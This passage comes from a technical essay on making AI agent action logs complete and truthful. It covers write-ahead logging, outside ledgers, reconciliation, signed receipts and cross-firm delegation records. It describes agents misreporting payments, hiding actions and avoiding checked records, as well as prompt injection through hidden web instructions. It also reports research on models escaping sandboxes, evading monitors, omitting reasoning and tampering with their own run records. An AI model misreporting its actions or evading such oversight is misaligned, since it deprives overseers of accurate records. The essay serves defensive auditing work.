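None of the five records what other people do in response to a permitted request. The purchasing agent could email a colleague in accounts to ask for the second payment. The log would then contain an accurate record of the email but no record of the payment. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees, and any recorder on the agent's side would probably need the same exclusion.

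### Writing the entry before the action

Even a well-placed recorder can miss an action if it writes the entry afterwards. If the agent makes a payment and the machine crashes before the recorder writes the entry, the payment goes unrecorded. Databases have dealt with this problem for decades through write-ahead logging, which writes each change to a log before making it.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The system, built at Meta and published in April, gives each agent its own append-only log, called the AgentBus, and splits the agent into four kinds of program that communicate through the log. The driver consults the language model and proposes actions, voters judge the proposals, the decider counts the votes, and the executor carries out the actions the decider has approved.

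Each entry has a type, and each program can append or read only the types it has permission for. Here is how the $5,800 payment would go, with a voter that checks the limit in entry 1:

| Step | Type of entry | Who may append it | The $5,800 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention | Driver | Pay the supplier $5,800 |
| 2 | Vote | Voters | Against, because the limit is $5,000 |
| 3 | Commit or abort | Decider | Abort |
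| 4 | Result | Executor | None, because the executor never acts |

If the sum had been $4,800, the voter would have approved it and the decider would have appended a commit. Only after that would the executor have paid and added the result. This log also shows that the agent tried to overspend, whereas Zhang's would have had no entry for the aborted payment.

The permissions matter most for the executor, which is the least trustworthy part because it runs code written by a language model. It may append results but not votes or commits, so it cannot approve its own plans. It also runs on separate infrastructure from the voters and the decider so that it cannot replace their programs. The rules for how many votes a commit needs are also stored in the log, and only privileged administrators can add them. One available rule commits everything without a vote, so the company gets a record but nothing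 is checked beforehand.

#### When the log matches the world

Balakrishnan and colleagues define a property they call **consistency**, which says that the world matches the log. Let I1 to In be the committed intentions in order. Let E0 be the environment at the start, meaning the files, databases and accounts the agent can affect, and let Ek be the environment after the executor has supposedly carried out the first k intentions. The log and the environment are consistent if, for every k from 1 to n:

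```
Ek = the result of faithfully executing I1, ..., Ik on E0
```

Suppose the company's account starts with $20,000 and the log contains one committed payment of $5,800. To match the log, the balance must be $14,200. If it is $8,400, the executor has paid twice.

A payment can break the company's rules while the log stays consistent with what happened. If the voters wrongly approve $5,800 and the executor pays exactly that, the log still matches the world. Consistency fails if the executor runs code that changes the executor itself, so that it does one thing and reports another. Because the log still looks orderly in that case, the paper suggests comparing it with the environment to catch the mismatch, but does not build a tool for this.

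The definition also assumes that only the agent changes the environment. In most companies other people pay from the same account, so the paper gives a looser version, which requires only that each action be carried out faithfully given the environment just before it. Read literally, this version does not rule out a hidden payment, because the second $5,800 leaves the account between two committed actions, when changes by other people are allowed. To rule it out, the company would need an account that only this agent uses, or a list of every payment and who made it.

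Writing the entry first therefore guarantees the order of actions that go through the log, but it does not force every action through it. Which actions can bypass the log still depends on where the recorder is placed. The executor has access to live systems and runs whatever code the driver proposed, so a committed script can do more than a voter expected from reading it.

The tests did not fully separate the programs either. The driver ran in the same place as the executor, and only one of the three versions the researchers describe can keep the two apart. They had no source code to modify for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they used its hooks, which call an outside program before a tool runs. They describe this as a bare minimum integration. A hook cannot control what a tool does after letting it start.

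#### Crashes and costs

Logging an action before executing it replaces one uncertainty with another. After a crash, the log may contain a commit with no result, and nobody can tell from the log whether the action happened. When LogAct's executor restarts, it appends a special result entry rather than automatically repeating the action. This entry leads the driver to ask the model to inspect the log and the environment, and any repair goes through the voters as a new intention. For example, a purchasing agent that crashed during a payment would find the commit and could ask the bank whether the payment went through before paying again.

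In one demonstration, an agent was working through 2,000 folders so slowly that the researchers stopped it after 1,184. A second agent read the log to find where the work had ended, rewrote the slow code and processed only the remaining 816 folders.

Logging takes little storage. A 30-second task produced about 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was the fixed instructions that the agent software sends to the model. Voting adds more overhead. The researchers measured it on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which attackers plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. They used an older model that often followed those instructions.

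| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| A voter with fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Fixed rules, which a language model can overrule | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

The fixed rules made tasks 58% slower, and the combination made them 82% slower and used 13% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). The tasks were short, so even these large percentages add little time. An extra six seconds hardly matters for a purchase that takes two days to deliver.

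The security figures overstate how secure the system is, because the researchers had a language model write the rules after looking at the older model's runs. The 1.4% of attacks that still succeeded needed only a reply, not an action on the environment, so the driver never proposed anything for a voter to block. A company therefore has to decide whether a message to a user or supplier counts as an action. It should count if the agent can promise a supplier $58 a unit in a chat window.

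### Waiting for a copy outside

LogAct logs each action before the agent takes it, but whoever runs the log could still remove the entry later. Airlock prevents this for new HTTPS connections, the encrypted kind that carry most web traffic. The agent cannot open one until an outside service holds a record of it.

The ledger program runs beside the supervisor, where the agent cannot reach it. It records the policies in force, the decisions on file requests, the connections the agent opens and the traffic that leaves the machine. It numbers and chains these records, groups them into windows, and sends the Merkle root of each window to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service run by Microsoft. Each submission also includes as many of the records as fit into 8 KiB. If somebody deletes the local copies, investigators still have those records and a count of the ones that didn't fit.

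When the agent asks for a new HTTPS connection, the ledger closes the current window immediately, and the connection opens only after that window is anchored with the outside service. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. File accesses go ahead at once, and their records follow in a window that closes every two seconds by default. Plain HTTP requests do not wait either, nor do DNS queries, which look up the numeric addresses of websites.

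The wait adds 259 milliseconds to each new connection, mostly because of the outside service's response time, which has a median of 213 ms. In tests on 12 tasks, the agent opened an average of 14.6 such connections per task, mostly to call its language model, which added 3.8 seconds in total. The average task took 95.0 seconds instead of 91.4, or about 4% longer. Splitting the agent and the supervisor between two machines had already raised the average from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, so the whole arrangement makes tasks about 11% longer. These figures are estimates because no processor with the required Arm features was on sale at the time, and the researchers used a small board that imitates them.

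Recording a file request takes about a microsecond. The busiest run made 236,000 requests, and recording them took 0.16 seconds in total. If the requests had each waited for a 213 ms response, one at a time, the run would have taken about 14 hours. A sensible design makes irreversible actions wait for a response and lets the others proceed without waiting.

The drawback is that an intruder who takes over the supervisor's machine can destroy the records that have not yet left it, which cover the last few seconds of file accesses, plain HTTP requests and DNS queries. That is long enough to copy a customer list and send some of it out, hidden in the names the intruder looks up through DNS. An operator worried about this could block plain HTTP and send all DNS queries through a server that keeps its own log.

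The ledger also records less about each action than a payment log would. For a connection, it stores details such as the destination but not the content, and it summarises all the reads and writes to an open file in one record. If the purchasing agent sent a second payment over an open connection, the ledger would not add another connection record. The company would still need a gateway that can parse payments, with Airlock underneath to make sure nothing bypasses it.

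Because actions have to wait, the agent can't open new HTTPS connections if the outside service goes down, and it soon can't reach its model. Certainly's certificate system, by contrast, kept running without its logger. Stopping is right for payments, but it will annoy people, and somebody will suggest switching the recorder off. The company should decide in advance who may do that, and require an entry when they do.

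### How Wall Street's messages escaped the archive

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, to preserve their business communications. For many years it also required them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. A 2022 amendment lets them keep a full audit trail of changes instead.

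The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021) describes how staff at the bank's securities business bypassed its archive by using their phones to discuss work over text message, WhatsApp and personal email. This went on from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm preserved none of those messages, and some of that evidence is permanently lost. Staff did not hide the practice from colleagues, and the senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy used these channels too.

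The SEC would have lacked the records it needed even if every stored message was intact, because the recorder covered only the official channels and the business had moved to other channels.

The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, learned of the practice from communications it received from a third party, which showed that JPMorgan's traders were using personal texts and WhatsApp (CFTC, 2021). The regulator had already subpoenaed the bank for messages about certain trades. Some of the traders' messages fell under that subpoena, but the bank had not produced them. When the regulator raised this, JPMorgan said it already knew that the practice was widespread.

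The SEC began investigating other firms. Sixteen of them gathered messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders, and the investigation found unrecorded business conversations at all 16 (SEC, 2022). Eleven more firms settled the following year, and the SEC (2023) put the total so far at 30 cases and over $1.5 billion in penalties. Three of the 26 firms in the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) and one of the 12 in its *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) had reported their own violations, and they paid much less than the others.

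| SEC announcement | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1,110 million |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million |
| Total of these five | 66 | $1,979.85 million |

There were other settlements between these. The SEC's annual results, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), put total penalties since December 2021 at more than $2 billion from more than 100 firms. With the January 2025 round, the SEC's penalties total at least $2.06 billion. This excludes the CFTC's fines, which include $75 million for JPMorgan.

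A gap this large opened without an elaborate conspiracy, because WhatsApp was convenient and clients used it. An agent could likewise go around a slow or broken gateway just to finish its task, without meaning to hide anything. But a company has far more control over an agent than over its staff. Although it can't confiscate every banker's phone, it can build the agent's environment without a second channel.

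### Finding what is missing

No company can be sure it has closed every route, so it also needs ways to notice a gap.

Sequence numbers are the oldest way to detect missing records. An accountant who finds cheques 101 to 107 and 109 in the books asks what happened to 108, because the printer numbered the cheques before anybody wrote on them. Most logs, including Zhang's, number an entry only when they append it, so the numbers can expose a lost or deleted entry but not an action the agent never logged.

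Numbering exposes an omission only if the system that carries out the action assigns the numbers. The payment service, for example, could number every order it receives from the company. If the log contains receipts 41 and 43 but not 42, an auditor can ask the service for the missing one. This would still miss the purchasing agent's card payment, which didn't go through that service.

If a log has no entries since noon, the agent may have had nothing to do, or the recorder may have stopped. To distinguish the two, Airlock's ledger writes a heartbeat, a record that shows only that the recorder is running, every ten seconds when nothing else happens. If the log is silent for longer than that, a verifier knows that the recorder has failed or that somebody has cut it off.

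A heartbeat shows that the recorder is running, but heartbeats can continue on schedule even if the link from the gateway breaks and actions stop reaching the recorder. An operator can test the whole path by having the agent do something harmless at set times, such as fetching a particular web page every hour, and checking that each action appears in the record.

The most powerful method is reconciliation, which means comparing the log with records that somebody else keeps. The second $5,800 payment bypassed the runtime, the gateway and the payment service, but it will be on the card statement. Matching is easier if the gateway puts the log's entry number in the reference field of every payment. A statement line without an entry number is then either an agent payment missing from the log or a charge unrelated to the agent, such as a bank fee.

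Some mismatches will be false alarms, because a payment made on the last day of the month may appear on the next statement and a refund has no matching action. The auditor should get the statement directly from the bank, since an agent with access to the company's mailbox could alter a copy sent there.

Other outside parties also keep useful records. A supplier has its own list of orders, and a cloud provider can log each access to a stored file. The company that supplies the language model bills for its use, so if it bills for 40 calls and the log contains 31, nine calls are missing from the log.

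Many actions appear in outside records only by chance, as the traders' messages did. Suppose an agent has hidden 20 actions, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in some outside record that the company checks. If these chances are independent, each action stays hidden with probability 0.9, and all 20 stay hidden with probability 0.9 to the power of 20:

```
P(at least one appears) = 1 − 0.9^20
                        = 1 − 0.12
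                        = 0.88
```

The company has an 88% chance of noticing at least one. The table gives this chance for other numbers, and for records that are less likely to contain the action.

| Hidden actions | 10% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 44 | 99% | 59% |

Even incomplete outside records are therefore likely to expose a habit, and one discovery is enough to start a proper search, as it was at JPMorgan. However, these records are poor at catching an act that happens only once.

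Assuming independence overstates the chance of detection. If the agent sends all 20 hidden messages through one private mailbox, and only one recipient has outside copies, then either all 20 turn up or none do, and the chance of finding any stays at 10%. An agent that knows which records the company checks can also avoid them. Checking several unrelated sources without telling the agent which ones brings the real odds closer to the calculated ones.

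The company should not rely on chance to find a single payment. The card statement lists every charge, so it will almost certainly reveal the second $5,800 if somebody thinks to check that card. The list of accounts to reconcile should therefore include every account, card and credential the agent could have reached, not just those it was supposed to use.

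## Checking whether the entries are true

Even a log with no gaps can contain an entry that was wrong when the recorder wrote it. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $5,800 but reports $4,800, and the recorder copies that report into entry 7. The hashed data then includes the false amount, and the witnesses countersign a root that depends on it. A year later, an auditor can use the hash to prove that nobody has changed entry 7, but the entry will still understate the payment by $1,000.

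### Five kinds of misleading entry

| Kind | What the log contains | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Entry 7: paid the supplier $4,800 | The agent paid $5,800 |
| Partial truth | Entry 5: the manager approved the order | The manager did, but the agent's request left out the price |
| Wrong label | Entry 7: refund, $5,800 | The $5,800 was a payment |
| False reason | Entry 2: chose this supplier for its fast delivery | The agent obeyed an instruction hidden on the supplier's web page |
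| Hijacked recorder | Entry 8: goods received | Nothing arrived, and an intruder wrote the entry |

The false statement is the easiest to catch, because one line on a bank statement contradicts it. The partial truth can't be caught that way, since the manager did approve the order. The event format in *Agent Flight Recorder* helps by storing the prompt the approver saw alongside the answer. The paper also recommends a signature that links the approver to one specific action, so that an approval of "100 units" cannot later be treated as approval to buy them at any price.

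A wrong label can make a search of the log misleading. If the only payment above $5,000 is labeled as a refund, Crosby and Wallach's searchable tree would produce a valid proof that the log contains no payment above that amount. The label could be a deliberate lie or the mistake of a program that sorts transactions into the wrong category.

Schneier and Kelsey warned that no entry format can prevent false entries once an intruder controls the recorder. If the intruder records a delivery, the entry will carry a genuine signature whether or not the goods arrived, so someone has to check with the warehouse.

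### Claims and observations

The agent's account of its own action is a claim. The bank's receipt, the change log a database keeps of its own tables and the value a tool returns are observations from other sources. They can be wrong too, but the agent would have to corrupt or deceive a second system to make them so. A useful record therefore names the source of every field, as this version of entry 7 does:

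| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 100 units, as agreed | Agent's claim |
| Within the limit | Yes | Agent's claim |
| Sum requested | $5,800 | Gateway, from the request it forwarded |
| Status | Paid | Payment service's reply |
| Sum debited | $5,800 | Bank's signed receipt |

An auditor can immediately see that the agent's second claim conflicts with the sums below it. The recorder has to fill in the last column, which labels the source of each entry, because an agent that chose the labels could mark its own claims as the bank's. If the agent copies an observation into the log itself, the entry counts only as a claim unless it includes the bank's signature.

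One way to enforce the labels is to use typed entries, as Balakrishnan and colleagues do in LogAct, so that a reader knows a result came from the executor. But the executor runs model-written code, so its report that a payment went through is weaker evidence than a bank receipt.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies the distinction to what an agent tells its user. The system borrows from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy to sort each statement by its basis, such as direct tool output, inference, outside testimony or the absence of a result. "The supplier quoted $58" should match a tool's output, while "the supplier seems reliable" is an inference. The runtime signs a receipt for every tool call, using a key the model cannot access, and a checking program compares the agent's statements with the receipts.

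Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial replies, two-thirds of them with planted errors. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies, adding about 12 milliseconds to each reply. It caught 82% of inferences presented as facts, a lower rate partly because it relies on the model to label its own inferences. Real agents presumably make mistakes less often than in this test. If 10 replies in 1,000 were false, the same overall rates would produce about nine correct warnings and 40 false alarms.

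The receipts also have a flaw. In Basu's format, the signature covers a hash of the tool's output but not the result count or the extracted facts, which the checking program uses for its comparisons. Someone with write access could change those fields and the signature would still be valid, although Basu says changing the count would invalidate it. An auditor would need the original output to notice the change.

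Real evidence can also be attached to the wrong claim. An agent could support its $4,800 entry with a real receipt for $4,800 from last month, and both the entry and the receipt would pass their own checks. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by binding each claim to the exact passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps that produced the claim. For payments, the entry number in the reference field, which also helps with reconciliation, links each payment to its entry in much the same way.

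### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, is often the only part of a trace that gives a reason for an action. It is still a claim, and an outside party such as a bank cannot confirm it.

Researchers test such claims by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. A study described in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models were still substantially more faithful than other models, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

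*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research indicating that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, but that a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent's stated reason for choosing between two price quotes is therefore weak evidence of why it chose, because a model can make that choice without any written working. Its working for a reconciliation of 40 invoices should be more informative, because the model is more likely to need it.

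Models now need written working for fewer tasks. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's December warning, says that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models working without written steps could solve only maths problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. A separate test on a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

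AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Earlier in 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI judged that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk at that point. The company's researchers were more worried by November, when Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining helps models solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

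#### Whether to commit reasoning to the record

*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves reasoning out partly because some contracts forbid logging it. Its format also varies between providers and versions, and the text may contain private or proprietary material. A sealed record can also give a false explanation more authority than it deserves. If an auditor reads that the agent chose a supplier "for its fast delivery", the valid hash beside those words does not reveal the hidden instruction.

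Recording may change the reasoning too. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A company that rewarded agents for how their recorded reasoning looked would add to the problem by training them to write acceptable reasons. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the reasoning of its most advanced models.

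The argument for recording an agent's reasoning is that its actions alone reveal too little. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts, all of which succeeded. It missed less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. OpenAI has also reported agents that tried to tamper with their own run records, and their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. After GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

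The case for recording an agent's reasoning is stronger than the case against, provided the log marks the reasoning as the agent's claim. The text can sit in a separate store with only its hash in the log, so that nobody can reword it after an incident without being detected. Readers should give more weight to reasoning that incriminates the agent than to reasoning that clears it. For example, "I will enter $4,800 so that the budget looks fine" is strong evidence against an agent, but "I checked the limit" is only weak evidence that it did.

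### Receipts from the other party

Whoever received or processed a payment is usually the best witness to it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that would make every service an agent calls a witness to the request. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. After handling the request, the service writes a receipt and encrypts it with that key. It then signs the receipt with its own key, which the agent never holds and so can't use to forge one, and publishes it in a public log. The owner later finds the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

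In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and checking one took 0.28, excluding network time. Each receipt is 467 bytes because it contains hashes of the request and reply instead of their full text. If the agent falsely logs a request to pay $4,800, the hash of the logged request won't match the one in the payment service's receipt. The mismatch shows that the entry is false but doesn't reveal the true sum, unless the service adds it in an optional field.

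Someone who steals a service's key could use it to sign backdated receipts, so Sello rejects any receipt that the log received after the key was revoked, whatever date the receipt carries. Sello has no such defence against a dishonest service. A supplier that wants to be paid has an incentive to sign a receipt for goods it never shipped, and nobody can tell from its signature alone whether it shipped them. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services, which works only if the action involved more than one.

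Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Figuera says that no services use Sello in 2026 and that they have little reason to start. A company can already get most of the benefit for payments from its bank, which issues records the agent cannot write. A search or a file edit may have no such record.

### Replaying the run

An auditor who has no outside receipt can try running the software again. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, worked out how Alice can check software that Bob runs on his own computer:

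1. Bob's machine records every message in and out, along with unpredictable events such as the timing of interrupts, in a hash chain.
2. Each message it sends to Alice includes a signed hash of the log so far, which she keeps.
3. Alice later obtains the log and checks it against those hashes.
4. She starts a trusted copy of the software in the same initial state, feeds it the same inputs and compares the outputs.

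If the outputs differ, Bob's machine did not run the agreed software. Alice doesn't need to trust the recording program, because a false log that matches her hashes would still have to make the trusted copy produce the messages she received. The researchers tested this method on the online game Counterstrike and detected all 26 cheats they had downloaded. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames a second, and the log grew by about 148 MB an hour. Alice can save time by replaying only some segments, but may then miss a fault with lasting effects.

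This method is hard to use on language-model agents because the trusted copy may give a different answer to the same input. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the next one. The answers differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, which is occasionally enough to change the next token.

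Software that keeps the order fixed produced the same answer all 1,000 times. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it initially cut the amount of text a server could generate by about 61.5%, and a later version reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces this overhead by enforcing repeatable output only for the requests that need it. A company could use it only for payment decisions, for example. The auditor would still need the same model, type of processor and software version, which may be hard to find a year later.

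*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls model output nearly deterministic and cites work in which more than 98% of tokens matched when researchers regenerated a text with fixed settings. Such a match is good evidence that roughly the right model wrote the text, but it is less useful for checking a payment, where a single token could change $4,800 to $5,800. In the paper's own tests, code repeated perfectly, but prose varied so much that the paper set the pass mark at 10% matching characters. Texts from different providers' models matched by 11.4% on average, so the wrong model could pass, although the paper describes that figure as below the mark.

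*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids the difficulty by recording the model's output and treating it as an input. The auditor feeds the recorded tool call to the runtime and checks that the runtime sends an order for $5,800. This tests the surrounding software but not the model, so a forged model reply would also pass this check. The provider would have to sign each reply to rule out forgery.

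Shah's method is mainly meant to find which step caused a failure, but it can also test whether an agent's stated reason was the real one, which few methods can do. An investigator could rerun the choice of supplier 50 times with the hidden instruction on the supplier's page and 50 times without it. If the agent usually switches to another supplier once the instruction is gone, the fast delivery it cited was not the real reason. The method needs simulated tools so that the test runs don't place real orders, and Shah has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes. The usual alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step at fault, and the best such method was right about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

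### Proving which program ran

Hardware attestation, the processor's signed statement of which program it is running, lets an outsider check a recorder without rerunning anything. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests attesting the gateway as future work. A supplier would then not have to trust the company's claim that its gateway was unmodified, though stolen keys and hardware leaks would remain a risk. The slowdown can be modest, at about 7% for Airlock's two isolated machines.

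Attestation shows which program wrote the entry, but not whether the entry is true. An attested recorder will enter $4,800 if its published program copies what the agent reported, but $5,800 if the program reads the amount from the outgoing request. A buyer should ask where the attested program gets its information.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular program produced a particular output, without revealing the private data involved. It could show that the agreed model chose the supplier and that nobody had swapped in a cheaper model. Basu reports that one such system for agents needs minutes per query and that another is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Those delays might be acceptable for a rare, very large transaction. Basu's more basic objection is that a model can run correctly and still give a false answer, so even an instant proof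 would not show that the answer is true.

### The oracle problem

Blockchains have the same limitation. The computers on a chain can check that a payment has a valid signature and that the payer has enough money, because the chain contains both facts, but they cannot check the price of a part or what is in a warehouse. An outside service, called an oracle, has to report such facts, and the chain stores whatever it reports. Developers call this the oracle problem.

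Synthetix, a trading platform on Ethereum, let users trade tokens that followed the prices of currencies and other assets. On 25 June 2019, an outside source of its prices began intermittently reporting the Korean won at 1,000 times its real value. A trading bot bought and sold at the false prices and, by Synthetix's account, made a paper profit of more than $1 billion in under an hour. Ethereum worked correctly, but its computers all permanently recorded the same wrong price. The bot's owner later agreed to reverse the trades in return for a reward.

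A common defence is to take the median of several sources. With five sources, two can be wrong by any amount and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. This fails if the sources copy one another, and many facts don't have five sources. For entry 8, the company might compare the supplier's shipping record, the carrier's delivery scan and a count by its own warehouse staff, because these parties at least have different reasons to lie.

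### When a fixed false entry is still useful

Defenders of write-once records reply that a false entry is valuable because nobody can withdraw it. If the agent logs spending of $4,800 on Monday and the bank statement later shows $5,800, the company learns about both the overspending and the misreporting. With an ordinary file, somebody could have corrected the figure before the auditor arrived, and the company would never have learned that the agent misreported it.

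A false entry can be exposed if it is specific and independent evidence survives. "Paid $4,800" is easier to disprove than "paid the supplier as agreed", which is open to interpretation. Somebody also has to compare the entry with the evidence, which Cloudflare failed to do for the 1.1.1.1 certificates. And the log must fix the entry before its writer learns what the other evidence shows, because otherwise the writer can make a false account consistent with it.

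The threat of later exposure deters only those who will bear the consequences. A supplier may lose a customer over a false receipt, but an agent that the company will replace next week may lose nothing. An operator confronted with a damaging entry can blame an intruder who took over the recorder. Later proof also doesn't help a second agent that pays as soon as it reads a false approval, so that agent needs the manager's signature before it pays.

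Honest mistakes also stay in the log, so the operator needs a way to correct them. The recorder should add a new entry that refers to entry 7 and gives the right amount, the reason for the correction and its source. An auditor can then see whether the correction came an hour after the payment or the day after the audit began.

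## Linking the records of many agents

The purchasing agent has worked alone until now, so one company's log covered the whole run. But many tasks pass through several agents that belong to different companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel it. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and the user has to know which one before demanding a refund.

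Three intact logs may not be enough to answer that question. Each company records only its own agent, and nobody can join the logs into one history unless each entry identifies the entry it responds to in another log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this a broken attribution chain.

An agent that deals with several others can also tell them different things. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, give the example of a machine with 10 units of storage to lend that promises 5 units to one borrower and 8 to another. Each promise is within the limit, so neither borrower can see the problem until they compare the promises. Similarly, the purchasing agent could tell the manager that the parts cost $4,800 and tell whoever pays to send $5,800. This resembles a log operator's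 split view, except that the agent's own messages conflict, and the log operators may all be honest.

### Handing the payment to another firm

Suppose the company now pays through an outside payment firm, and the purchasing agent asks that firm's agent to pay the supplier. Each company has a recorder that signs entries with a key its agents cannot use.

The request should include evidence of what the purchasing agent may spend. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign the limits of a task and the period they cover before the agent starts, and that an append-only log publish this signed record. Here the manager signs a mandate to pay this supplier up to $5,000 by Friday, and the agent attaches it to the request. The two logs then grow like this:

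| Step | Log and entry | What the entry records | What it cites from the other log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, 7 | Request to pay the supplier $5,800, with the mandate | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Payment firm, 212 | Request received | Hash of the company's entry 7 |
| 3 | Company, 8 | Acknowledgement received | Hash of the firm's entry 212 |
| 4 | Payment firm, 213 | Supplier paid $5,800, with the bank's receipt | Hash of the company's entry 7 |
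| 5 | Company, 9 | Confirmation received | Hash of the firm's entry 213 |

The method comes from PeerReview. Let C be the chain values in the company's log and D those in the payment firm's log. In simplified form:

```
C7   = H(C6 ‖ request)
D212 = H(D211 ‖ request ‖ C7)
C8   = H(C7 ‖ acknowledgement ‖ D212)
```

The company sends the request with C6 and its signature on C7. The payment firm computes C7 itself and discards the request if the signature doesn't match. Otherwise it logs the request and returns D211 with its signature on D212, so the company can make the same check.

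The payment firm can't invent a request, because entry 212 must contain the company's signature. The company also can't later remove the request, or raise the price limit in entry 1, without contradicting a value that it signed and the payment firm kept. Neither side has to show the other its earlier entries.

Two firms that cite the same record must hash the same bytes, which normally requires a shared canonical encoding. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) links the entries of a single log without a shared encoding by hashing each record exactly as its writer transmitted it. The same rule would suit records cited by two firms.

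### Who authorised the $5,800?

The company sees $5,800 on its bank statement and refuses to cover the $800 above the limit. An arbitrator asks the payment firm for the request, C6 and the company's signature, then recomputes C7 and checks the signature. If the company produces a different version of entry 7, it won't match C7. The arbitrator then compares the request with the mandate and the bank's own record.

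| Request the company signed | Mandate attached | Sum the bank sent | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,800 | None | $5,800 | The company's agent asked for this sum, and the payment firm did as asked |
| $5,800 | Up to $5,000 | $5,800 | The purchasing agent exceeded its authority, and the payment firm should have refused |
| $4,800 | Up to $5,000 | $5,800 | The payment firm paid more than the company requested |
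| None | None | $5,800 | The payment firm cannot show that anyone asked for the payment |

In the second case both sides made a mistake, and their contract has to determine who bears the loss. A thief with the company's key could also have made the request.

Longer chains need a limit on how much authority each agent can pass on. In Zhang's system for personal computers, an agent can delegate only part of its remaining permissions and budget. If the purchasing agent has $5,000 and passes on $4,800, it has $200 left to give anyone else. This works because one program on one computer keeps the running total.

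Two payment firms have no such total. The purchasing agent could show the same mandate to both, and each would pay $4,800 and keep an accurate record of a payment within the limit, even though together they had paid $9,600. In the IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a draft from March, an authorization server checks and signs each delegation before it is passed on in an access token. Such a server could refuse to approve the mandate a second time, but only if both firms used the same server.

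An agent's authority can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises days later that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, then closes a deal for more than $10,000.

### One answer for each log position

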